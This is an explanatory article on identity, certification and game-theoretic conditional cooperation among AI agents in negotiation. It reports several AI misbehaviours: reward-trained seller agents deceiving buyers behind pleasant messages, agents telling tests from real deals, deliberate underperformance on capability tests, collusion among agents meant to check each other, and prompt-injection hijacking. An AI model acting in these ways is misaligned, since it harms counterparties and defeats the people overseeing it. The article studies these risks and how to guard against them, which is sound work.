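# Verified identity and certification as assurance that other people's AI agents are restrained

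## Why a restrained agent needs to know what it is dealing with

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching websites, sending messages or paying for goods. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. As more principals leave buying, selling and negotiating to agents, those agents increasingly meet other people's agents, and neither side can see how the other works. Verified identity and certification are a proposed remedy. An agent would present proof of who provides it, what software it runs and what conduct it is committed to, and other agents would deal fairly with it because of that proof.

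Fair dealing here means restraint, which is forgoing gains for one's principal that come from deceiving, exploiting or harming a counterpart (the agent, person or firm on the other side of the deal). The case for certification rests largely on who bears the losses that result from restraint.

### What one-sided restraint costs

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes a deal in which one agent buys a kilogram of white rice from another. The buyer can get the rice elsewhere for $2.00, so the buyer's agent should pay no more than that. The seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00, so the seller's agent should accept no less. Any price in between leaves both the buyer and the seller better off, and a price of $1.50 splits the $1.00 difference evenly.

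Suppose neither agent knows the other's limit, and they agree to set the price halfway between the limits they state. If both tell the truth, the price is $1.50 and each principal gains 50 cents. If the buyer's agent truthfully states $2.00 but the seller's agent claims it cannot go below $1.80, the price is $1.90, and the seller gains 90 cents while the buyer gains 10. If the buyer's agent also lies, claiming it cannot go above $1.20, the stated limits no longer overlap. The agents must then keep haggling or walk away from a trade that both principals wanted.

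Language models may not profit from such misstatements, although the arithmetic suggests they would. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in 320 simulated grocery negotiations each. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one agent knew both limits, it scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, so it was regularly misleading, but it gained nothing by this. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides and only the seller's agent knew both limits, the buyer took about 70 per cent of the gains.

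When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the money it made as a seller, prices rose by 35 to 47 per cent of the amount at stake, depending on the training method. Honesty fell by as much as 0.72 points, although deception was not part of the reward. With one method, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals and the two sides' combined gains shrank. These results come from one small model in one-off simulated bargaining, but they show that an ordinary commercial objective can lead to exploitation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) lists earlier studies in which marketplace agents behaved worse when honesty did not maximise their payoff.

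A principal whose agent gets the worse deal may not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when a stronger model was selling and $38 when a weaker one was, yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. The gap came from differences in model strength, not dishonesty, and instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. This was a friendly market among colleagues, but if people miss a disadvantage that large, complaints after the fact will do little to protect a restrained agent's principal, and knowing beforehand what kind of agent is on the other side would help more.

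### Restraint as a game

Fixed payoffs make it easier to compare policies across many deals. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its counterpart.

| | Counterpart restrained | Counterpart unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent unrestrained** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. An agent that exploits its counterpart gets 5 instead of 3 if the counterpart is restrained, and 1 instead of 0 if it isn't. If both agents reason this way, each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

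A restrained agent's disadvantage grows as more of the population becomes restrained. Let *p* be the share of counterparts that are restrained toward everyone. A restrained agent then earns 3*p* on average, and an unrestrained one earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The difference, 1 + *p*, always favours the unrestrained agent and rises with *p* because there are more restrained agents to exploit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the same pressure among agents that share a limited resource. It argues that an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to others that extract more, and concludes that voluntary restraint fails and shared rules have to enforce the limits. This argument rests more on incentives than on measurement, but the payoffs above lead to the same conclusion.

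Now suppose that a marketplace fines agents for exploiting restrained counterparts, and that the fine takes 3 off the exploiter's payoff.

| | Counterpart restrained | Counterpart unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent unrestrained** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The result is an assurance game, in which restraint is each side's best choice if the other side is restrained too. A restrained agent still earns 3*p*, but an unrestrained one now earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. So even in this much friendlier game, an agent that is restrained toward everybody does better than an unrestrained one only when *p* is above one half. With 60 per cent of counterparts restrained, it earns 1.8 against 1.6; with 40 per cent, it earns 1.2 against 1.4.

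Both calculations concern unconditional restraint, which an agent shows to every counterpart. Conditional restraint is shown only to counterparts verified to be restrained themselves. If verification never fails, a conditionally restrained agent earns 3 with restrained counterparts and 1 with the rest, an average of 1 + 2*p* in either game. If every restrained agent follows this policy, an unrestrained agent can exploit nobody and always earns 1. Conditional restraint then earns more even when only a tenth of the population practises it, by 1.2 to 1. Imperfect certificates change these figures, because an unrestrained agent that passes a check by mistake can exploit its counterpart. An agent can withhold restraint without cheating, for example by keeping its limit private or insisting on payment in advance.

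*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws an analogy with browsers, which flag websites that lack a secure connection. A certification system could likewise warn agents against dealing with counterparts that lack certain safeguards.

Conditional restraint works because it changes the counterpart's best choice. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that one player can resolve a prisoner's dilemma by credibly committing to cooperate if and only if the other player does. The other player then prefers to cooperate, for a payoff of 3, rather than defect, for a payoff of 1. An unconditional commitment would not have this effect, because the other player could still get 5 by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues add that conditional commitments are usually much harder to construct, probably because they bind an agent to a more complicated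 pattern of behaviour.

A bare promise is much easier to make, so it provides less assurance. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter that persuades its counterpart to be restrained earns 5 instead of 1, so it has a strong reason to promise restraint too. Promises are more credible in games like the assurance game. Dafoe and colleagues discuss a version in which announcing cooperation is enough, because a player whose announcement is believed does best by keeping to it. In their version, a player that does not cooperate earns nothing whether or not it is believed, so it has no motive to mislead. Under the assurance-game payoffs used here, an exploiter earns 2 if its counterpart believes the promise and 1 if not, so it still has a motive to mislead, though a weaker one than in the prisoner's dilemma.

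A good record doesn't guarantee restraint, because an agent can build up trust over many dealings and then break it when the stakes are highest. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal.

### Four things to establish

Conditional restraint therefore needs evidence. Whoever checks that evidence and acts on it is the relying party, and before extending restraint it has to establish four things about the agent it faces:

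- who stands behind it;
- what configuration it runs, meaning the model, instructions, tools and safety filters that make up the running agent;
- what conduct it is committed to;
- whether the credential it presents belongs to the instance now in the conversation.

Chan and colleagues use "instance" to mean an agent running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same agent can behave quite differently.

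These are separate questions about whether an agent is trustworthy, because answering one does not answer the next.

It is useful for a relying party to know which company stands behind an agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to a licence plate, which gives an injured party someone to pursue. It also makes it harder for one person to pose as a crowd. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals. But the relying party still does not know what the company is running. The same firm may operate dozens of agents on different models and rewrite their instructions overnight, and its customers may modify the agents further. Reid and colleagues note that outsiders ordinarily cannot inspect a counterpart's design and configuration.

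Even if the relying party learns the agent's exact configuration, it cannot tell from it how the agent will behave. The instructions may call for fair dealing, but Reid and colleagues stress that whether the agent honours a principal's commitment depends on how it interprets that commitment while running. The agent's messages may also show little sign of a problem. The sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained kept their messages bland and pleasant while their price offers moved past what the buyer could afford. Somebody has to test such a system, and tests cover only some of the situations it will meet. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint.

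A sound assessment of conduct may still concern a different agent from the one presenting it. An operator could submit a scrupulous agent for testing and deploy a ruthless one under the same name, or a thief could steal the credential. Impersonating an agent, provider or certificate holder is called spoofing. Even the right instance with the right credential may have changed since it was assessed, by gaining new tools or reading a malicious message that redirects it. Chan and colleagues list matching certificates to instances among their open research questions.

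### How certificates work

Websites face a simpler version of this problem and have a working solution to part of it, which begins with digital signatures. A website's owner generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner's computer can sign any message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message and nobody has altered it since, but it does not show who that person is.

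Certificates supply the missing name. A certificate is a statement that an issuer has digitally signed and that others can check. On the web, the statement is that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name, such as a shop's. The issuer first tests the claim, for instance by asking the applicant to place a particular file on the website, which only someone in control of the site can do. It then signs the statement with its own private key. Browsers come with a list of issuers their makers trust and those issuers' public keys, so a browser can check the certificate of a shop it has never visited.

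When the browser connects, the shop's server sends its certificate, and the browser checks the signature, the domain name and the expiry date. Since anyone can copy a certificate, the browser also requires the server to sign fresh data from this connection. An impostor with a copied certificate can't produce that signature because it doesn't have the private key.

A certificate sometimes becomes unreliable before it expires, most obviously when someone steals the private key. The issuer can then revoke it by publicly withdrawing the statement it makes. Revocation helps only relying parties that check for it, and only after someone has noticed the problem and told the issuer.

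This system establishes very little about the shop itself. A swindler who controls a domain name can get a valid certificate for it as easily as an honest trader can. Agent certificates would have to cover much more. Chan and colleagues suggest that they might list the tools an agent can use, its degree of autonomy, or how it handles sensitive information. The signatures would work as they do for websites, but the issuer's test would be harder to design. Placing a file on a website proves control of it, but no equivalent test can establish whether an agent will mislead its counterparts over the next thousand deals. Chan and colleagues therefore want certificates to contain only claims that current science can support.

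The link between the certificate and the thing it describes is also weaker. A fresh signature proves that someone with the private key is at the other end of the connection. If the agent's operator holds that key, they can switch to a different model and every signature will still be valid. Remote attestation is meant to close this gap by providing signed evidence, usually from hardware, that a particular program is running on a distant machine.

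It is also harder to decide when to revoke an agent's certification than when to revoke a stolen key, because an agent's conduct may drift without any definite event. Chan and colleagues point out that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated as it continues to operate. An agent can also close deals much faster than an issuer can investigate a complaint, so much of the damage may occur before the issuer revokes the certification.

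## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code

A relying party that accepts a certificate trusts the issuer's claim about an agent. Game theorists have studied a limiting case in which this trust is unnecessary, because the agents are computer programs that read each other's complete source code before acting. Their results indicate how much conditional restraint could achieve if verification never failed, and which problems would remain.

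### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Suppose two principals face the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section once, with no marketplace to fine a cheat and no future dealings to protect. Instead of choosing an action, each principal submits a program that takes the other's source code as input and then either cooperates (shows restraint) or defects (exploits the other side if it can). The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither principal could earn more by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

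*Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) attributes the concept to a 1988 paper by Howard. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised it in 2004. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces this program to a 1984 paper by McAfee, and it also appears in Howard's and Tennenholtz's work.

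If both principals submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each principal earns 3. If one principal submits any other program, the texts differ and the remaining copy defects. That principal then earns 1 if the new program defects or 0 if it cooperates, and both are worse than 3. Neither principal can earn 5 by exploiting the copy, because a program that behaves differently must have a different text, and the copy checks the text before it acts.

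Requiring identical text is very strict, though. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that someone from a different community might write a slightly different version of the same program, and the two versions would then defect against each other. A renamed variable or an extra space would be enough. Each principal would earn 1 instead of 3, although both wanted to reward fair dealing. The program also defects against one that always cooperates, earning 5, because that program's text is different too. To avoid such failures, principals have to agree in advance on the program's exact text.

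### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A better test would look at what the other program does. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches all proofs up to a maximum length and cooperates if it finds one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. It is a more practical relative of FairBot, which Bárász and colleagues proposed in 2014 in work on agents with unlimited time and memory.

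No other program can exploit DUPOC, because DUPOC cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, provided the maximum proof length is large enough. This is hard to foresee, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on whether the other finds a proof about the first. This looks like a regress that no finite proof could complete, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 per cent expected defection.

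The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if there were a proof of it, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If there were a short enough proof of it, both programs would find that proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Anyone can confirm this from the code without knowing what the programs will do. The theorem's condition therefore holds, so a proof of cooperation exists, and the programs find it.

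The argument behind the theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Write a sentence S that reads "if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate". Logic allows sentences like this.
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. Adding a few lines turns it into a proof that both programs cooperate, because that is what S says will follow from its own proof.
3. Both programs would find this longer proof and cooperate. So a proof of S would indeed lead to cooperation. This is exactly what S states, which means that the reasoning so far amounts to a proof of S.
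4. Since S now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, since real programs can't search forever. They also show that the result doesn't require cooperation to be certain. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. If *q* is at least one half, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 per cent when *q* is 95 per cent.

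The same logic can also produce defection. Two copies of CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other if their maximum proof length is large enough, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and so seems friendlier than DUPOC. The prediction that both will defect fulfils itself in the same way. Critch and colleagues suggest a lesson for human institutions. Two companies that cooperate only because they can't see each other's internal workings could stop cooperating once they can, so they should first adopt a policy of cooperating when they know the other side will.

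When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so DUPOC earns 5 and CUPOD earns 0 in the payoffs used here. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a proof system that they specify. CUPOD is DUPOC with cooperation and defection swapped, and they show that two programs related in this way always choose opposite actions when they meet. Since no program can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC must be the one that defects. DUPOC therefore always protects its own principal from exploitation, but it is not restrained toward every program that is restrained toward it.

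DUPOC can cooperate with many differently written programs, but only if their cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues note that a program with tangled code would get no reward for being cooperative if DUPOC couldn't analyse it. The search is also slow, because checking proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Both programs could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first, but that shortcut has to suit the details of each program, which brings back some of the need for shared standards.

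### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another program does by running it. But if two programs each try to simulate the other and then copy its action, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever acts. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple solution in 2019. Each program first cooperates with some small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action.

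With that probability, two such programs run an average of 19 nested simulations before one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another. The program one level up cooperates in response, and so does each program above it, up to the real ones. The table below compares the exact-copy program, DUPOC and the simulating program, using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and assuming that DUPOC has enough room for its proofs. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the program named on the left.

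| | Differently worded version of itself | Program that always cooperates | Program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy program** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **DUPOC** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Simulating program** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.95, 1.2 |

The simulating program loses a little by acting without checking 5 per cent of the time, because a defector can exploit it on those occasions. The defector still averages only 1.2, whereas its principal would have earned 3 by submitting a cooperative program.

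Cooper and colleagues favour simulation partly because it works on programs whose code is hard to interpret, and partly because it responds in the same way to programs that behave identically. With more than two players, however, the simulations may never end. If every program simulates two others, each simulation starts nearly two more on average. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how many levels of simulation will run. They also prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based method can sustain every outcome that programs can sustain by comparing text.

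Simulation also requires that a program can't tell whether it is being simulated. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that shows two agents a simulation of their encounter before they act. If only the real agents see such a simulation, they know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect. Cooperation becomes stable if the simulated agents also see simulations, because every agent then has to allow for the possibility that it is simulated and that the real counterpart is watching. Kovarik and colleagues show that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the game with no known end.

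### Cooperating with similar programs

All of these methods need the other program's code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that programs can cooperate in a model where each receives only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. They suggest that a mediator could provide this number.

In one of their examples, each principal chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the difference between the two thresholds, plus random noise between 0 and 1, is no higher than its own threshold. The noise is drawn independently for each program. The payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma above, except that exploiting a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the difference is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate and earn 3 each.

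Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can sometimes exploit the other. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, which raises the number that both programs receive. Its program cooperates 80 per cent of the time, but the other program now cooperates only 90 per cent of the time. The principal that lowered its threshold earns 2.9 on average, which is less than it earned before.

This depends on how much a program can gain from exploitation. If exploiting a cooperator earned 5, as in the original table, the same change would raise the principal's average payoff to 3.08, and full cooperation would not be stable with this measure of similarity. A similarity score can support cooperation only if a program that moves slightly toward exploitation loses more from the other side's reduced cooperation than it gains by exploiting.

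Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complex prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gave each side −1 and full defection gave each side −5. Two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs, the networks started from random settings. They generally ended up defecting, and no run led to real cooperation. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated opponents. The networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. Much of the cooperation from the first stage of training disappeared once the networks began adapting to each other. Other researchers have since tried giving similarity scores to language models.

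### Too many stable outcomes

Reading each other's code makes mutual restraint stable, but it also makes many other outcomes stable. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. According to Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as Cooper and colleagues state it, programs can sustain any set of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by some choice of actions, including random choices. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did all they could to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this minimum is 1, which a player can always secure by defecting.

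Mutual restraint, which earns each side 3, meets both conditions. So does an arrangement in which the buyer's program always cooperates and the seller's program exploits it 60 per cent of the time. The buyer then earns 1.2 on average and the seller 4.2. To make this stable, each principal submits a program that plays its part only if the other program matches the expected text exactly, and otherwise always defects. If the buyer submits a fairer program, the seller's program defects every time and the buyer earns at most 1, so the buyer can't do better by changing its own program, even though it is being extorted.

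Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If one principal submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than submit the same program, which earns it 1. Even two principals who want to cooperate may fail. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues observe that in repeated games, which have similar folk theorems, strategies from different equilibria typically don't cooperate with each other.

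Outcomes may be better in practice. Kovarik and colleagues argue that principals must agree to hand their decisions to agents that others can simulate, so they will probably do so only if they all expect to be better off than they would be otherwise. This makes outcomes worse than the status quo unlikely, but a buyer that would otherwise earn 1 might still accept 1.2. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues have a more encouraging result for similarity scores. They show that, in a class of games in which both players have the same options and payoffs, any equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting another, gives both players the same payoff. The main reason is that a principal earning less than its counterpart could do better by copying the counterpart's program. The result requires a measure of difference that treats both players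 alike and is lowest for exact copies. It also doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 5 for exploitation, because the class includes only games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does.

### Seeing only part of the other program

Agents will rarely have complete information about each other or none at all, so Duclaux and colleagues modelled the cases in between. Each program receives a probability for every program that the other might be, instead of the other's code. Each program also has a caution level. At 0.8, for instance, it cooperates if there is at least an 80 per cent probability that the other is a program it would cooperate with. The researchers measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that these probabilities remove. A transparency of 0 means they reveal nothing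 about the other program, and 1 means they identify it exactly.

Their experiments used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Two programs earned 2 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, it earned −1 and the other earned 3. Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and tested nine levels of caution. Programs were harder to tell apart the more similarly they behaved in one set of experiments, and the more similar their code was in another. The researchers calculated the equilibria for every combination and also simulated populations of programs meeting at random, in which any program that earned more than the average became more common.

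Under full transparency, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. Every fully cooperative equilibrium included DUPOC. Defectors could invade a population made up only of programs that always cooperate, because they can exploit unconditional restraint. Against a population of DUPOC, none of the eight programs could do better than DUPOC itself.

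With less information, cooperation depended on a sharp transparency threshold. When the information reflected behaviour and programs had a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14 when the information reflected behaviour and 0.07 when it reflected code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Lower caution makes cooperation easier but riskier, because a program that accepts an 80 per cent probability can cooperate with an exploiter. A relying party that accepts an imperfect certificate takes a similar risk.

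These thresholds come from eight very simple programs and one set of payoffs, so they shouldn't be treated as estimates for real markets. The outcomes of some pairings also depend on an unsolved problem in logic, and Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. They also don't prove that greater transparency always increases cooperation. They treat such cooperation as possible collusion, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another could use what they know of each other's code to work together against the people relying on them.

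One of their proofs, which applies more generally, shows what happens when both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. If neither player chooses a program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Information about a counterpart therefore supports cooperation only if it reveals something about the counterpart's conduct. A credential that only names the company behind an agent would not support cooperation in a one-off deal without later consequences, because the company could still change how the agent behaves.

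### Why language models are different

A language model can be treated as a program in this sense. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that its source code would include its architecture, its prompt, the settings that control randomness in its output, and its weights, which are the numbers it learned during training. But developers of leading commercial models generally keep the weights secret, and a company may not want to show its agent's prompt to the people it is bargaining with.

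Publishing a model's weights would not make its conduct easy to verify. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe weights as a huge, unstructured list of numbers that other agents can't interpret. Feeding one network's weights into another would also take an impractical amount of computation. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If DUPOC met an agent built on a language model, it would probably find no proof of cooperation and defect, even if the agent was going to cooperate.

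Simulation avoids the need for proof, but someone must still be able to run the other agent without it noticing. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable agent might always be able to run some experiment that reveals it is in a simulation. Testing an agent from the outside has the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if the relying party sees only the agent's responses to certain test inputs, the agent can behave differently on all other inputs without detection. Tests can deter exploitation only if the agent can't distinguish them from real deals.

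Lin and colleagues propose a return to readable code. In their system, a language model writes its strategy as a short program, and another language model reads that program and writes its own in response. They report success in several simple coordination games and in a game where agents gather food on a grid. These tasks mostly reward agents for working together, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work against a counterpart that profits from cheating. The short program also has to be the one that makes the decisions, because an agent could otherwise publish a fair bargaining program and then negotiate by some other means.

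Kovarik and colleagues expect, however, that agents could cooperate without sharing all of their code, just as someone can show that they have no plans to betray a partner without handing over their bank password. An agent would have to disclose the parts that determine how it treats its counterpart, along with evidence that those parts are in use.

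## Agent IDs and certificates as proposed by Chan and colleagues

A company that won't publish its agent's code can still have someone else vouch for the agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each running instance of an AI system have an ID that counterparts can check before dealing with it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues combined this ID with identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company, and certification, which provides assurance about the agent itself.

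### What an agent ID contains

Identity binding means authenticating a person or company, as a bank does with a new customer, and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Agents are not legal entities, so the link gives anyone an agent cheats a person or company to pursue. It could also provide evidence that an agent entered a contract on somebody's behalf. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when someone needs it for a legal claim, or the agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without naming them.

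Certification involves claims about the agent's properties and behaviour. The claims could come from the agent's user, its deployer (the organisation that runs the system for users) or an outside auditor.

The ID consists of a unique identifier for one instance, plus information about that instance or links to that information. Besides certificates, Chan and colleagues suggest including a system card, which is a published description of the system, and a record of past incidents. They would also link each instance to any agents it has created. Without those links, if a user had one agent set up several others to make scam calls, investigators could not easily trace the calls to a common source.

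### An encounter from request to revocation

Suppose a restaurant's agent wants to order rice from a wholesaler's agent that it has never dealt with. The steps below combine several of Chan and colleagues' examples.

The restaurant's agent first asks for the other agent's ID. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that could make this ID misleading. An attacker could alter it in transit (tampering), invent an ID and attribute it to a reputable author (ID spoofing), or use a genuine ID for a different agent (instance spoofing). An encrypted connection protects against tampering, and the author's digital signature protects against ID spoofing. To prevent instance spoofing, Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding the ID to the instance's messages, so that a copied ID is useless by itself. The restaurant still has to trust the ID's author to be honest and to avoid mistakes,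 and Chan and colleagues set both problems aside.

The restaurant's agent then checks the certificates. It is about to share account details, so it needs evidence that nobody has hijacked the wholesaler's agent through prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in text that an agent reads. A deployer or auditor could scan the instance's history for such instructions and add a certificate to its ID. If the certificate is missing or comes from an issuer the restaurant doesn't trust, the restaurant's agent can refuse the deal or continue on safer terms, such as payment on delivery.

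Suppose the certificate is valid, but the wholesaler's agent reads a malicious message the next day and starts demanding payment for goods that nobody ordered. The restaurant's agent ends the exchange and reports the ID to the deployer. Other customers report the same ID, so the deployer can see that one agent is behind all the complaints. The deployer investigates and shuts the agent down, and the issuer revokes the certificate. Without an ID, each business could block the agent's account or internet address, but the agent could move on to businesses that had never heard of it. If the restaurant has already lost money, it can use the identity binding to find someone to sue.

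This only works if the deployer responds to the reports. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the deployer may not respond, and that some users run agents themselves, without a deployer.

### Who could check the claims

Chan and colleagues suggest that a certificate might also cover an agent's capabilities, in addition to the tools, autonomy and handling of sensitive information mentioned earlier. They leave open who should make each claim and how anyone would verify it.

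Tools are probably the easiest to certify. A deployer knows which tools it has connected to an agent, and an auditor with access to the deployer's systems could confirm the list. But if a user runs the agent on their own computer, the issuer may have to rely on what the user reports.

Capabilities matter because a stronger agent may be better at hijacking a weaker one through prompt injection, so a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself. An evaluator could measure capabilities with standard tests, but users can modify an agent afterwards. Chan and colleagues expect that accounting for such changes would require analysing a log of the agent's behaviour, and how to do this without exposing private data is still an open problem. The operator also has a reason to make its agent look weak, and could tell it to do badly on the tests.

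An agent's level of autonomy is how much it may do without human approval. The principal and the deployer know what they have authorised, and an auditor could check the approval settings and records. But a record that someone clicked "approve" doesn't show that they read what they approved. Chan and colleagues note that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complex, and that agents under closer human oversight are not necessarily more trustworthy.

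An agent that receives sensitive information might promise to delete it from its context and memory after use. This promise is closely related to restraint, since a buyer that reveals its price limit would like the seller's agent to forget it. The deployer controls the storage, so it could know whether the agent has deleted the information. An auditor could inspect the deletion software, but would find it much harder to show that nobody had made a copy first.

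Even if all four claims in a certificate are accurate, the agent could still deceive its counterpart, for example if it has been instructed to lie about its price limit. In some cases the counterpart can check the agent's work instead of the agent itself. Chan and colleagues give the example of a software engineering agent, whose code the customer can test without knowing how reliable the agent is in general.

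### The "races to the top" argument

Chan and colleagues suggest that certification could lead to what they call races to the top, in which competition encourages better behaviour. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Issuers certify properties that benefit an agent's counterparts, such as the use of mechanisms that support cooperation.
2. Counterparts check for these certificates and refuse to deal with agents that lack them, or offer those agents worse terms.
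3. Agents without certificates get fewer good deals, so users switch to certified agents.
4. Developers build the certified properties into their agents to attract those users.

The process could reinforce itself, because refusing uncertified agents costs a business less once most agents have certificates.

Website encryption spread in a similar way. Chan and colleagues point out that it gradually became the norm without central enforcement, as browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted it. Browser warnings put unencrypted sites at a disadvantage, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, automated the process of getting a certificate.

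The comparison with websites is limited because a browser can detect for itself whether a connection is encrypted, while an agent checking another agent's certificate of good conduct has to rely on the issuer's judgement. The argument for certifying agents therefore depends on several assumptions that are easier to satisfy for websites.

One condition is that enough relying parties insist on certificates. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier, a certified, restrained agent earns 3 per deal if all relying parties are restrained toward certified agents. An uncertified exploiter earns 5 from relying parties that don't ask for a certificate and 1 from those that ask and withhold restraint when it has none. If 30 per cent ask, the exploiter averages 3.8 and has no reason to change. It earns less than the certified agent only when more than half of relying parties ask, and the required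 share is higher if the certificate costs money.

Certificates also have to reflect how agents actually behave. An exploiter that can get a certificate earns 5 even from relying parties that check. Developers would then compete to obtain certificates rather than to build restrained agents. Chan and colleagues mention TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking.

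Finally, agents must not be able to hide that they are agents. A business that refuses agents without IDs will still want human customers, so an uncertified agent can try to pass as a person. It could also pass as ordinary software, which doesn't have an ID either. Tests to tell people from machines are unreliable and may get worse as agents improve. Chan and colleagues propose attracting agents to separate channels with faster and more reliable service, where a business could require IDs. They warn that the opportunity to do this might not last, since agents that can use ordinary websites well have less to gain from a separate channel.

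### Limits and risks of the proposal

Some properties that an issuer could verify may be impractical or invasive to check, such as whether an agent has ever interacted with another particular agent. Chan and colleagues warn that if an issuer certifies a property it can't verify, the certificate could give a false sense of security. This can be worse than no certificate, because a buyer that trusts the certificate may reveal a price limit it would otherwise have kept private.

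Even accurate information can go out of date. Chan and colleagues observed in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original system card. They suggest regular audits to catch such errors.

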